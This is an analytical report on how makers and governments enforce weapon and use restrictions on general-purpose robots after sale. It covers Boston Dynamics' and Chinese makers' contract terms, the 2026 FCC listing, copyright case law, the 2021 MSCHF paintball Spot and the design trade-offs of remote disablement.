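# Enforcing Use Restrictions on General-Purpose Robots After Sale

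## Restrictions on robots and the control a sale gives up

A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot sold for many tasks, whose owner decides what it does by adding software and payloads. The best-known kinds are humanoids and four-legged machines about the size of a dog. The same four-legged robot can read gauges in a refinery, carry a camera into a damaged building or, with a gun bolted to its back, threaten people. Makers and governments therefore set use restrictions, which are rules in contracts or regulations on what a robot may do, where, and for whom. These rules are harder to enforce than to write, because the maker no longer has the robot after the sale, the first buyer can resell it, and anyone who holds it can change its software.

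Lawmakers have not agreed on how to describe these machines. The GUARD Act, an American bill of 2026, identifies humanoids and quadrupeds by their "2 or 4 articulated limbs". *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, points out that this leaves out any robot with six legs. British rules on company takeovers describe robots by function. Under *Schedule 2 Advanced robotics*, the machine must, among other things, be capable of "multifunctional physical actions". Neither approach determines what a given robot will do. The foundation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* notes that the same hardware acts more or less independently depending on the software it runs. This is the main difficulty for use restrictions, because a seller can inspect the robot it ships, but the robot's eventual use depends on programs and attachments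 that a buyer may add a year later.

### Who forbids what

Makers mostly restrict how their robots are used. The terms of sale of Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the four-legged robot Spot, forbid buyers to turn its products into weapons or use them to harm or intimidate people or animals. They also forbid uses that break privacy or civil rights law. Home use can be off limits too. When the company opened general sales of Spot in 2020, it warned that it had not certified the robot as safe in the home or near children. These restrictions do not exclude whole classes of customer, and Boston Dynamics welcomes police forces, fire brigades and the military as buyers, for work such as inspecting suspicious packages and unexploded ordnance.

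Governments look first at who receives a robot and where. Export rules in the United States and the European Union stop many goods from reaching military users in particular countries, and sanctions block nearly all exports to some destinations. Since July 2026 the United States has also kept out new robot models based on where they are built. Makers' rules can conflict with governments' rules. A maker may be willing to sell to an army that its government forbids it to supply, or a government may want to arm a robot whose maker forbids it.

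The makers' best-known common position dates from October 2022, when six companies released an open letter against arming their robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Five of them build robots, while Open Robotics is known for the Robot Operating System, a free software kit that many other robots run. The letter followed a few people's publicised home-made attempts to arm commercial robots, including a Unitree Go1 with a gun on its back. The companies argued that putting weapons on robots that anyone can buy, and that can reach places where people live and work, creates new dangers and would damage public trust in the industry.

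The signatories promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software they develop for them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended applications "when possible" to avoid weaponisation, and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

These promises differ considerably in strength. A company can keep the pledge not to arm its robots whatever its customers do, because it controls its own conduct. The review of intended applications covers only people who deal with the maker, and only before anything has gone wrong. The companies promised to explore technical features but gave no date or design. They also did not say what a signatory would do if it found one of its robots armed. They conceded that their commitment alone was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

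The letter also contains a narrow exception for states. In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signatories say they "are not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This wording covers technology that governments already had, and the pledge not to weaponise the signatories' own robots makes no exception for government customers. Still, a company whose government wanted to arm its robots could cite the sentence to justify doing so, and no outside body exists to decide whether that reading is correct.

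### Cheaper robots and unknown buyers

A maker can review a customer's plans only if it knows who the customer is. Spot cost $74,500 when it went on general sale in 2020, a price that firms, universities and public agencies could pay but few private people would. A year later the Chinese maker Unitree announced the Go1, priced from $2,700. Humanoid prices have fallen too, with Unitree offering its G1 from $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 from $5,900 in 2025. Makers shipped about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, more than 5,500 of them from Unitree.

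A robot's price affects the maker's relationship with its buyers as well as their number. Boston Dynamics describes talking with prospective customers about their intended uses before a sale and continuing to advise them afterwards. A company can afford to do this for a robot that costs as much as a luxury car, but it is much harder for one that costs less than a good bicycle and is sold through a web shop. When a dealer takes the order, the maker may know only the dealer, and once the first buyer resells the robot privately, even the dealer's records are out of date. Later sales by dealers, used-robot sellers, private owners and re-exporters make up the secondary market.

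### What a maker still holds

A maker can keep six ties to a robot after selling it, and an ordinary sale affects each one differently.

| What the maker may hold | What it allows | After an ordinary sale |
|---|---|---|
| Title, the legal ownership of the machine | Taking the robot back | Passes to the buyer |
| Software licence | Setting terms on running the maker's software | The maker keeps the copyright, but later owners may never have agreed to the terms |
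| Network link | Seeing the robot's state, changing or stopping it | Lasts until the owner disconnects |
| Firmware keys | Deciding which low-level software the robot's chips accept | Stay with the maker, if it built the check in |
| Parts and repair | Refusing service, or seeing the robot again | Stay with the maker while nobody else supplies them |
| The owner's name | Warning, suing or reporting someone | The maker knows it after a direct sale, perhaps not after a dealer's, and seldom after a resale |

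Firmware is the software on a device's chips that runs its motors, battery and start-up. The keys are secret numbers the maker uses to sign that software so that the chips will accept it.

In an ordinary sale, the seller gives up title immediately and can no longer simply demand the robot back if the buyer breaks the terms. A lessor can, as Boston Dynamics could when it leased Spot to selected customers from 2019, before it sold any. A seller needs another way to enforce its restrictions, and it gradually loses track of who owns the robot as it is resold.

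The maker's remaining means of control last after the sale, but most need some cooperation from whoever has the robot, who must connect it, keep running the maker's software, or bring it in for repair. Firmware keys depend less on cooperation because the check runs inside the robot, though an owner can bypass it by replacing the chips or circuit boards. Control also depends heavily on decisions the maker made before the sale. If it never built in a signature check, it cannot add one later to a robot that no longer accepts updates.

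### From misuse to remedy

Every method of enforcement requires the same three steps. Someone must learn of the misuse, someone must identify the robot and the person who holds it, and someone must then act against one of them by stopping the machine, withdrawing service, suing, prosecuting or refusing the next sale.

Methods usually fail at the middle step, tracing the misuse to a particular robot and its owner. A maker can learn of misuse from a video of an armed robot, but the serial number may be on a label that the video doesn't show, and the number may lead only to a dealer. A licence that bans weapons is of little use if the maker cannot identify the owner. A remote stop doesn't require the owner's name, but the maker must be able to tell which robot on its network is the one in the video.

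Built-in limits put all three steps in the robot. Its software detects the forbidden use and blocks the movement, so nobody needs to know who the owner is. But the limits depend on the controller (the computer and software that turn commands into joint movements), which an owner may be able to replace.

Three ordinary events put every method to the test:

- **Resale.** The robot passes to someone who never dealt with the maker and may not know that a restriction exists.
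- **Going offline.** The owner disconnects the robot, so that the maker receives no reports from it and can send it nothing.
- **A replaced controller.** The owner installs other software, perhaps an open-source controller, which anyone may read, change and install under an open licence. The maker's limits and licence terms may go out with the old software.

These events take very different amounts of effort. Reselling a robot requires an advertisement, and taking it offline may require only flipping a switch. Writing a new controller takes skill, but once someone publishes one, others can download it.

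Honest owners also resell robots, use them offline and replace their software. A company may sell surplus equipment, an inspection robot may work in a tunnel with no signal, and a university laboratory may write its own controller as part of its research. A maker therefore cannot treat any of these actions as evidence of misuse, and a method that prevented them outright would remove much of the reason people buy general-purpose robots.

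### Acting at the point of sale: the American listing of 2026

A state can stop robots before they reach an owner, so that it doesn't have to track them down after sale. The United States did this on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

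Most electronic devices need an FCC equipment authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country. Equipment on the list cannot get one, and every applicant must certify that its product is not on the list. A group of agencies convened by the White House chose the new category and sent the FCC a formal determination on 27 July. In *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the FCC concluded that the law required it to follow that determination. The new entry covers all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" except those with a Conditional Approval from the Department of War.

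The FCC adopted the determination's own definition, which Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reproduces. An advanced robotic device is a mechanical mobile device that meets all of these conditions:

- it can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- it operates at a distance from a human operator, on commands, on sensor data or on both;
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), counting any docking station;
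- it contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software, on board or remote, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command.

The definition excludes six groups: connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. It names humanoids and quadrupeds as examples but sets no conditions on legs, payload or purpose. It therefore covers much more than general-purpose robots. An FCC spokeswoman confirmed that it includes robot vacuum cleaners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*.

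"Foreign-produced" has a technical meaning too. A robot is not foreign-produced if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components, a share that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) adds that the parts requirement does not apply to commercial off-the-shelf goods, so a mass-market robot may need only American manufacture. The maker's nationality is irrelevant, so an American company that builds abroad is treated the same as a Chinese one. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the definition mentions the weights of AI models, but coverage depends entirely on the origin of the hardware, not the software. Putting an American controller into a foreign robot would not change its status.

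Makers can apply for a Conditional Approval until 1 January 2028. They must disclose their owners, a full list of parts and the origin of their software, and submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States.

The FCC (2026) states in its fact sheet that the listing does not affect previously purchased devices or purchases by the federal government, and that shops may continue to import and sell models it has already authorised. The listing therefore mainly affects future models. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) found that these were Chinese makers' concern. Morrison Foerster lists fines, cease-and-desist orders, seizure and, for wilful violations, criminal referral as penalties for importing, marketing or selling without authorisation. Misusing an authorised robot is not an offence under these rules.

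One part of the scheme does affect robots after sale. Equipment on the Covered List, including older models, loses access to the simplified procedure for changing a product after authorisation. Without a waiver, foreign makers could not have sent even security patches to robots in the United States. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. An update that stopped a robot from firing an attached weapon would presumably qualify, but the FCC has not addressed the case. Hardware changes need separate permission. The FCC first granted this for a robot in October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*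 reported that week that Intel had obtained a waiver for foreign-made factory robots.

One danger the agencies cited in explaining the listing was that hostile actors could use the robots' network functions to "remotely commandeer the robots". This concern complicates makers' own enforcement, because a maker needs the same kind of connection to stop a misused robot from a distance. The more reliably it can reach every robot it has sold, the more reason a foreign government has to worry.

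American authorities have gone further with drones. A week before the robot listing, the FCC asked for comment on a proposal to stop the import and marketing of some "military-grade" drones that it had already authorised (Pillsbury, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that DJI, the Chinese drone maker, disclosed in a court filing that the FCC had revoked authorisations for 14 of its existing products. The robot listing contains nothing comparable so far. Congress is considering a bill that would affect robots already in service. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, it would bar federal agencies from buying ground robots from companies tied to foreign adversaries and, starting a year after enactment, from operating them. The bill would apply to the agencies and the contractors they pay, but private owners could still keep and resell the same machines.

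## Sale contracts and software licences

The easiest way to restrict a robot's use after sale is to have the buyer agree to the restriction at purchase. Makers usually combine a sale contract for the machine with a licence to run the software that makes it walk. A buyer who breaks a promise in the contract owes the maker compensation. Someone who runs the software without permission may infringe copyright, which carries heavier remedies and which the maker can enforce even against people who never agreed to the terms. Makers therefore have good reason to tie their weapon bans to the software licence, but two American cases reached different results on whether breaking a licence term is infringement. In a case about model trains, a court held that it could be. In a later case, another court held that video game players who broke a ban on automated play had only breached a contract.

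### The Spot terms of sale

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (version dated 11 December 2025) combine a sale contract with a software licence. Under clause 4.2, the buyer takes ownership of the robot on delivery, but not of the software. The company defines software to include the robot's operating software, controller applications, programming interfaces and any other application. The buyer gets a licence to run this software on Spot for the period set in the sales order.

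Clause 5.2 lists the "Prohibited Uses" that void the warranty. They include intentional use of the robot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon", as well as illegal use, unstructured use in the home, and opening or altering the machine. The warranty lasts twelve months, or ninety days for consumables and bought-in parts, unless the customer pays for a service plan. After it expires, a customer who arms a Spot has no warranty to lose. Even before then, voiding the warranty only lets the company refuse repairs or charge for them.

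In clause 8.2 the buyer promises not to put the robot to any prohibited use. Breaking this promise is a breach of contract, whether or not the warranty still applies. In clause 8.4 the buyer also promises to follow the ethical principles on the company's website. American police and other public safety customers must also publish a policy on their use of Spot before delivery, covering weaponisation among other things. This last requirement is unusual because it lets outsiders check a customer's conduct against its policy, while only the company and the buyer can see the other promises.

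Clause 11.1 is the most powerful. If the customer intentionally uses the robot to harm or intimidate, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon, the software licence ends "automatically and immediately", and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". Illegal use and unstructured home use have the same effect. Opening or altering the robot voids the warranty but does not end the licence. The company needs no court order and does not have to warn the customer. The terms do not specify what evidence it needs or who decides whether a use was intentional. A customer who thought the company had made a mistake would have to sue in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, without a jury. In practice, the clause's effectiveness depends on the company's technical ability to reach the robot.

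Clause 10 limits what the two sides can claim from each other. Neither can recover indirect losses, and the company's own liability cannot exceed the price of the robot concerned or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Clause 10.3 lifts these limits for breaches of the promise on prohibited uses, the software licence or the ban on reverse engineering. Because the cap protects only the company, a customer who arms a Spot loses only the protection against claims for indirect losses. The right to claim those losses is valuable to a maker, because a video of its robot carrying a gun loses it orders and damages its reputation, and a court would probably class that harm as indirect. The customer must also cover claims that injured third parties bring against the company.

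Under the terms, the company has few ways to detect misuse. It has no right to inspect a robot it has sold. It may collect the robot's log data, but the clause on logs allows it to use them "to address Support Requests or to improve the performance of Products", which does not cover policing customers. A customer could therefore object if the company searched the logs for signs of a weapon.

### What a lease keeps

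Boston Dynamics publishes separate terms for customers who rent. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) carry the same date as the sale terms and ban the same weapon uses, but leave the company with far more control.

| | Sale | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the robot | Passes to the customer on delivery | Stays with the company |
| Weapon ban | The customer must not use the robot as a weapon | The customer must not do so and must ensure that nobody else does |
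| Inspection | No right to inspect | In business hours, on ten days' written notice |
| Passing the robot on | The owner can generally resell it, but cannot transfer the software licence | Forbidden without written consent |
| When the company may act | After a forbidden use | After a material breach, or on "credible information" that the customer intends one |
| Action against the robot | Disabling some or all functions | Repossession "wherever found" |

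The lessor can act earlier and on weaker evidence, because credible information about a customer's plans counts as a default even before a gun appears. It can then cancel the lease and claim the remaining rent, its costs and the replacement value of the robot. The remedies clause requires ten days' written notice but also allows repossession "without notice to Customer", and the company and a customer could well disagree about which term governs. The lease allows repossession "with or without legal process", but American commercial law lets a lessor take its goods back without going to court only if it can do so without a breach of the peace, so company staff could not break into a locked warehouse.

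Ownership also helps the company against people with whom it has no agreement. Someone who buys a leased robot from the customer generally gets no title, because the customer had none to sell, so the company can demand the robot back, though it still has to find it. The lease gives the company no express right to disable functions. An owner has less need of that right, but repossessing a robot takes days at best, and an armed robot may call for a faster response.

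### Remedies and disclaimers at other makers

Chinese makers publish shorter documents, and these differ in whether they let the maker do anything about a breach.

UBTECH's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) for Walker Tienkung Products* covers a humanoid robot that the Shenzhen company is initially selling for research. Customers must not deploy the robot for military or terrorist activities, and they must file a plan with the company before they develop new functions for it. If a customer breaks the policy, UBTECH may issue a written warning, suspend or end the right to use the robot, claim compensation that includes the cost of repairing its reputation, and cancel a developer's registration. UBTECH also commits to reporting suspected crimes to the authorities, which Boston Dynamics does not do in its terms of sale. The policy does not specify how UBTECH would stop a customer who ignored a suspension,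 and it does not expressly ban mounting a weapon. A private owner who armed the robot for a legal use that was neither military nor terrorist might breach only the duty to file a plan.

EngineAI, another Shenzhen maker of humanoids, has a broader ban but much weaker means of enforcing it. Its *Product Safe Use Statement and Disclaimer* requires the user to warrant that the purchase is for civilian commercial use only and to undertake not to use the robot for "military, weapon-related, or non-civilian uses". It even forbids "actual combat" with the martial arts routines that EngineAI supplies as a demonstration. A user who breaks the ban on military and weapon-related uses "shall bear all legal liabilities", but the document gives EngineAI no power to suspend, disable or recover anything. EngineAI's warranty ends if the user modifies the hardware or software, so a harmless modification has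 a more definite consequence than using the robot as a weapon.

In the disclaimer Unitree publishes for its robot dogs, buyers promise to obey export controls, to use the product only for legitimate purposes, and not to use it for terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or "military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". A buyer who mounted a pistol on a robot dog to frighten the neighbours would breach only the general promise of legitimate use, not any of the specific bans. That gives Unitree, which signed the 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots, a weak basis for acting against such a buyer. The disclaimer's only sanction applies to buyers under trade restrictions, who may be unable to register the product or use its functions. Most of the rest limits Unitree's responsibility for accidents. Unitree's *Terms & Policies* void the warranty after unauthorised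 modification but contain no rule on weapons.

A maker can sue for damages even if the contract lists no remedy, because general contract law supports a claim for a broken promise. EngineAI could therefore sue a customer over a weapon. But it has no way to enforce the restriction itself, and a cross-border lawsuit over a robot that costs a few thousand dollars would rarely be worth the expense. In practice, these disclaimers are useful after an accident, when the maker can cite them to argue that the user was at fault.

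### Breach of contract and infringement of copyright

A maker that sues a customer in contract for arming a robot must prove the agreement, the breach and the amount of its loss. The loss may be hard to quantify because the customer has usually paid the full price. To get an injunction, a court order to stop, the maker must normally show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot compensate for.

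Copyright law offers stronger remedies than contract law. In the United States, a copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss, normally from $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court can also award lawyers' fees. These remedies are available only when breaking a licence term counts as copyright infringement.

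Courts distinguish between conditions and covenants in a licence. A condition limits the permission itself, so a person who ignores it is acting without permission. A covenant is a promise by someone who already has permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

The Federal Circuit's August 2008 decision in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* depended on whether a licence's terms were conditions or only contractual promises. As Berquist (2008) recounts, Jacobsen had written software for controlling model trains and offered it free under the Artistic License, a public licence. Katzer copied and modified some of the files without describing the changes or including the licence information, though the licence required both. The district court treated this as a possible breach of contract and refused an injunction, because at that time infringement created a presumption of irreparable harm but breach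 of contract did not. The appeal court instead read the terms as conditions. The licence granted its rights "provided that" users met the requirements, and Filewrapper, a legal blog, notes that such words signal a condition under California contract law. Katzer's copying could therefore be infringement.

Jacobsen had given the software away, so contract damages would have been close to nothing. A robot maker whose customer has paid in full is in a similar position. Copyright has since become less helpful for getting an injunction. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, whose law governed Jacobsen's claim, stopped presuming irreparable harm in copyright cases. A copyright owner there must now prove that harm as well, so copyright's remaining advantage over contract is mostly in damages and fees.

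### Whether arming a robot infringes copyright

The Ninth Circuit's December 2010 decision in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* is closer to the robot case because it concerned how people used a program they were entitled to run. Blizzard made the online game World of Warcraft, and MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the game's early levels (Callahan, 2010). Blizzard's terms of use forbade such bots. To hold MDY liable for contributing to infringement, Blizzard had to show that the players who used Glider were themselves infringing.

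A computer copies a program into memory in order to run it, and that copy needs the copyright owner's permission. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2010), Blizzard argued that players who used a bot lost their licence, so every copy in their computers' memory became an infringement.

The court rejected this. It read the ban on bots as a covenant and also asked whether the forbidden conduct touched one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Without that second test, the court said in a passage quoted in Terekhov's mailing-list post *MDY v. BLIZZARD* (2010), a software owner "could designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement". Mondaq's *World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe Video Game Developer's Copyright* gives the example of a ban on harassing other players, which is a covenant because harassment does not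 involve any of the exclusive rights. The same reasoning fits a ban on using Spot to intimidate people.

Fixing a gun to a robot's back doesn't copy any software, and neither does firing it. If the owner alters the maker's code to help the robot aim, that may create an unauthorised adaptation, which does infringe. But the same alteration would infringe if it helped the robot carry a camera, because the infringement lies in altering the code. An owner who writes a separate program using the interfaces the maker supplies for such programs is doing what the licence permits.

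Boston Dynamics grants its Spot software licence "subject to your compliance" with the purchase documents, which resembles the conditional language in *Jacobsen*, and weapon use ends the licence outright. The company could therefore argue that an owner who starts the robot after arming it has no licence, so each new copy of the software in memory infringes copyright. American law allows the owner of a copy of a program to make the copies needed to run it, but *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case* (Sookman, 2010) explains that the court in *MDY* treated players as mere licensees because of the significant restrictions in Blizzard's terms. The Spot software terms are also restrictive, so this part of the ruling would help Boston Dynamics.

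The automatic termination argument is Blizzard's memory argument with an extra step. If a maker cannot turn disfavoured conduct into infringement by making the licence conditional on good behaviour, a court has little reason to let it do so by ending the licence automatically when the customer misbehaves. The terms also weaken the company's case by repeating the weapon ban in clause 8, under the heading "Your Covenants to Us". The company's position would be better if it told the owner that the licence had ended and the owner kept running the software, because the dispute would then be more about using software without a licence and less about the gun. Even so, a weapon ban is probably a contract term for most purposes, and it is uncertain whether the company could also enforce it through copyright.

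Neither precedent would bind a court hearing a Spot dispute, because the terms choose Massachusetts law and the courts of Suffolk County, and Massachusetts is outside the Ninth Circuit. Judges there could find the reasoning persuasive or reject it.

Blizzard did win on a different point. Glider evaded the software that Blizzard used to detect bots, and the court held that selling a tool that did this violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against circumventing technical protections. This suggests that a technical lock on a robot's software may have firmer legal support than a written rule about how people use the robot.

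### Who is bound, and how to prove it

A contract binds only its parties, a rule known as privity. The Spot terms bind the customer on the sales order, so if that customer sells the robot to someone who then arms it, Boston Dynamics has no contract with the new owner. The first customer has probably not broken the weapon ban either, because clause 8.2 of the sale terms covers only what the customer does. The lease also requires the customer to ensure that nobody else misuses the robot. The sale terms extend to "permitted successors and assigns", but this phrase refers to those who take over the contract, such as a firm that absorbs the customer, and not to someone who buys the used robot.

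The argument about licences matters for resold robots because a new owner who runs the maker's software without a valid licence could infringe copyright even without a contract with the maker. How far this liability extends depends on exhaustion, the rule that ends a copyright holder's control over a particular copy once it is sold.

A maker must prove assent even against the first buyer. American courts generally ask whether the buyer had reasonable notice of the terms and acted in a way that showed agreement. Boston Dynamics is well placed to prove assent because placing an order or paying for the robot counts as acceptance, the order names the customer, and each version of the terms carries a number and date. It has also ruled out any conflicting terms on a customer's purchase order.

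The other makers treat use of the robot as acceptance of their terms. EngineAI, for example, calls any use "unconditional acceptance" of its statement. A second-hand buyer who never received the manual can plausibly reply that they never saw the terms. UBTECH publishes changes thirty days in advance and treats continued use as acceptance, while Unitree reserves the right to revise its terms without notice. Both would have to show which version applied on the day of the misuse and that the owner had a fair chance to read it.

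A maker can require each new owner to register and accept the terms on a screen before the robot will work, so that the maker has a record of who agreed to what, even after a resale. This works only while owners need the maker's app or servers, and a buyer who gets a robot with a working account already on it may never see the screen.

Taking the robot offline leaves the contract in force, but the maker is less likely to learn of a breach. If the controller is replaced, the sale contract still forbids the original buyer to use the robot as a weapon, but the licence covers only the maker's remaining software, perhaps the firmware in the motors. Ending the licence then has little effect on an owner who has already installed other software.

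### The paintball-armed Spot of 2021

One buyer has tested such terms in public. MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective known for publicity stunts, paid about $75,000 for a Spot soon after the robot went on general sale, and mounted a paintball gun on it. On 24 February 2021 it let people take two-minute turns steering the robot from their phones and firing at the contents of a mock gallery. MSCHF wanted to counter the image of Spot as a cute dancing dog. Daniel Greenberg, its head of strategy, told TechCrunch that such robots would kill people sooner or later (*MSCHF mounted a remote-control paintball gun to Spot*, 2021).

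Boston Dynamics had tried to screen the buyer. Its vice-president Michael Perry told Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* that MSCHF had approached the company some months earlier about a creative project, then disappeared, and only later revealed the gun. A company that learns of a buyer's plan in time can refuse to sell, as Boston Dynamics had recently done with a haunted house that wanted a Spot to scare its visitors, but MSCHF already owned its robot.

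Boston Dynamics and MSCHF give different accounts of the company's offer. MSCHF wrote on its website that Boston Dynamics had promised it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun. Boston Dynamics told TechCrunch that this was "inaccurate". It said it had proposed that Spot paint the room with a brush held in its robot arm, and had offered technicians and a few spare robots to support the event. Both versions include extra robots and a project without the gun, so the dispute is mainly over whether the offer was an inducement or ordinary help with a joint project.

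Five days before the event, the company also warned publicly that any violation of its terms of sale would void the warranty and prevent the robot from "being updated, serviced, repaired or replaced". It did not say that MSCHF had violated the terms, and Perry admitted it was "unclear" whether the project did. The terms the company cited in 2021 banned illegal use and use to "harm or intimidate people or animals", and firing a paintball gun at walls in a closed room did not obviously fall under either ban. The company was also considering a term against unsafe modifications. The 2025 terms would give it a stronger case because they expressly cover use as a weapon or to enable "any weapon", but they do not define "weapon", so MSCHF could still have argued that a paintball gun is not one.

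Before the event, MSCHF's website also claimed that every Spot had a "backdoor override" that Boston Dynamics could use to stop it. Matt Rayfield, a programmer at MSCHF, told Digital Trends that the documentation seemed to imply a way to shut the robot down. Perry denied that the company could switch off a Spot instantly, but said it could revoke the licence linked to a robot's serial number, after which the robot "won't be active anymore". TechCrunch reported that this would take effect when the next firmware update was due.

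The robot did stop working properly. In an account by academics in The Conversation, the event ended with Spot "failing to function correctly", with no cause given, and Rayfield, in *Spot's Rampage*, recalls only that it "didn't make it very long". The gallery Perrotin goes further in its text on MSCHF's work, stating that Boston Dynamics "remotely disabled" the robot "via an undisclosed backdoor". The gallery offers no evidence and was presenting the buyer's side. The same text describes viewers gradually destroying both the room and the robot, which would be enough to explain a breakdown.

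The company could end the robot's licence and said so publicly before the event. It may have done so with MSCHF's robot, but this is unproven, and only statements from the buyer's side support the claim of a hidden override. The method Perry described was not secret, since he had explained it to a reporter. MSCHF later covered the dead robot in as many guns as would fit and turned it into a sculpture. Neither side is known to have sued, so no court has ruled on whether the paintball gun broke the terms.

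## Switching a robot off from a distance

Remote disablement means stopping a robot, or some of its functions, through a network or by refusing to renew a permission. Boston Dynamics reserves this power in clause 11.1 of the Spot terms, and during the dispute over MSCHF's paintball gun, the company described one way to use it. Remote disablement can end the misuse itself, whereas a lawsuit may win damages long afterward. However, it works only if the robot is still in contact with the maker or still has to check for the maker's permission before it runs.

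### From a report of misuse to a stopped robot

The maker has to complete four steps:

1. It learns of the misuse, perhaps from a video, a police request or the robot's own logs.
2. It works out which robot is involved and finds its serial number.
3. Its server sends that robot a signed stop command, or stops renewing the robot's expiring permission, a signed authorisation that the robot must renew from time to time to keep working.
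4. The robot's controller carries out the command, or finds that the permission has run out, and stops.

The second step is again the weak point. If no serial number is visible, the maker may have to compare the place and time of a video with its connection records. That could identify one robot in a small town but not in a city with hundreds of them, and it requires the maker to record where its customers' robots are.

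The signature in the third step prevents strangers from stopping other people's robots. The maker signs each message with a secret key, and the controller uses the matching public key, installed at the factory, to check the signature. The message must also contain the robot's serial number and a date or running number, so that nobody can record a genuine stop command and send it again later or to a different robot. An expiring permission is a similar message that authorises one robot to run until a certain date. The controller compares that date with its own clock, so the method works only if the owner cannot turn the clock back.

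A legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power remotely could make a humanoid fall on someone standing nearby. A safe controller would make the robot sit or lie down before cutting the power, or let it finish its current task and then prevent it from starting another.

Boston Dynamics appears to use the slower method. In an interview reprinted by FAD Magazine, the company's vice-president Michael Perry said a Spot without a renewed licence would eventually deactivate, which could mean days or months.

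### Stop commands and expiring permissions

A robot that relies on stop commands keeps working if a command doesn't reach it, while one with an expiring permission stops unless the permission is renewed.

| Situation | Stop command | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays online | Takes effect almost at once | Takes effect when the current permission runs out |
| The owner takes the robot offline | Has no effect until the robot reconnects | The robot stops when the permission runs out |
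| An honest owner loses the connection | The robot keeps working | The robot stops if the gap outlasts the permission |
| The maker's servers fail, or the maker goes out of business | Robots keep working and nobody can stop them | Every robot stops within one period |
| The robot changes hands | Still works, because the command goes to a serial number | Still works, for the same reason |
| The owner installs another controller | The new software may not carry out the command | The new software may not check the permission |

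Engineers would say that an expiring permission "fails safe", because a robot that loses its connection eventually stops, which is what the maker wants if the robot is being misused. The failure is safe only in the sense that it keeps the restriction in force. It is dangerous for a fire brigade whose robot stops in a burning building because its permission has lapsed.

A maker can combine the two methods by sending stop commands to robots that are online and letting the permissions of the rest expire. Neither method detects misuse, though. If an owner arms a robot, keeps it connected and never attracts attention, the maker's server will renew its permission to operate indefinitely.

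### How long a permission should last

Suppose a robot needs its maker's permission to work, and each permission lasts 30 days. An owner receives one on day 0, then bolts a gun to the robot and takes it offline on day 3. The robot will work for 27 more days. Even if the maker sees a video of the gun on day 4, a stop command would not reach the robot.

The result depends on when robots renew. If they renewed only on day 30, a lost connection that day would stop an honest owner's robot. It would be more sensible for a maker to let each robot renew every day it is online, so that it has close to 30 days of permission left whenever it goes offline. The robot in the example would then have last renewed on day 3 and could run until day 33.

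A shorter permission reduces the time available for misuse but stops more robots whose owners have done nothing wrong. Figures on how often robots lose their connection are hard to find, so this calculation uses invented ones. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 goes offline twice a year for innocent reasons, the fleet has 20,000 gaps a year. If the gaps last five days on average and follow an exponential distribution, so that short gaps are common and long ones rare, the share longer than *T* days is e^(−*T*/5). When permissions are renewed daily, a robot stops wrongly whenever a gap outlasts its permission.

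| Length of permission | Longest misuse after going offline | Wrongful stops a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | Practically none |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 50 |
| 14 days | 14 days | About 1,200 |
| 7 days | 7 days | About 4,900 |
| 1 day | 1 day | About 16,400 |

Suppose that ten owners a year arm their robots and take them offline. Shortening the permission from 30 days to 14 prevents up to 160 robot-days of misuse and causes about 1,170 more wrongful stops, or about seven for each day of misuse prevented. Shortening it from 14 days to 7 prevents only 70 more days of misuse and causes about 53 more wrongful stops for each. Going from 7 days to 1 causes about 190 for each day of misuse prevented.

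The exponential assumption underestimates wrongful stops for the longer permission periods, because real fleets include robots that spend months in a mine, on a ship or in a storeroom. If 500 of the 10,000 robots also spent two months a year out of contact, the 30-day permission would cause about 550 wrongful stops instead of 50, while the 90-day permission would still cause almost none. A maker should therefore check the longest time its customers' robots are normally out of contact before it sets the period.

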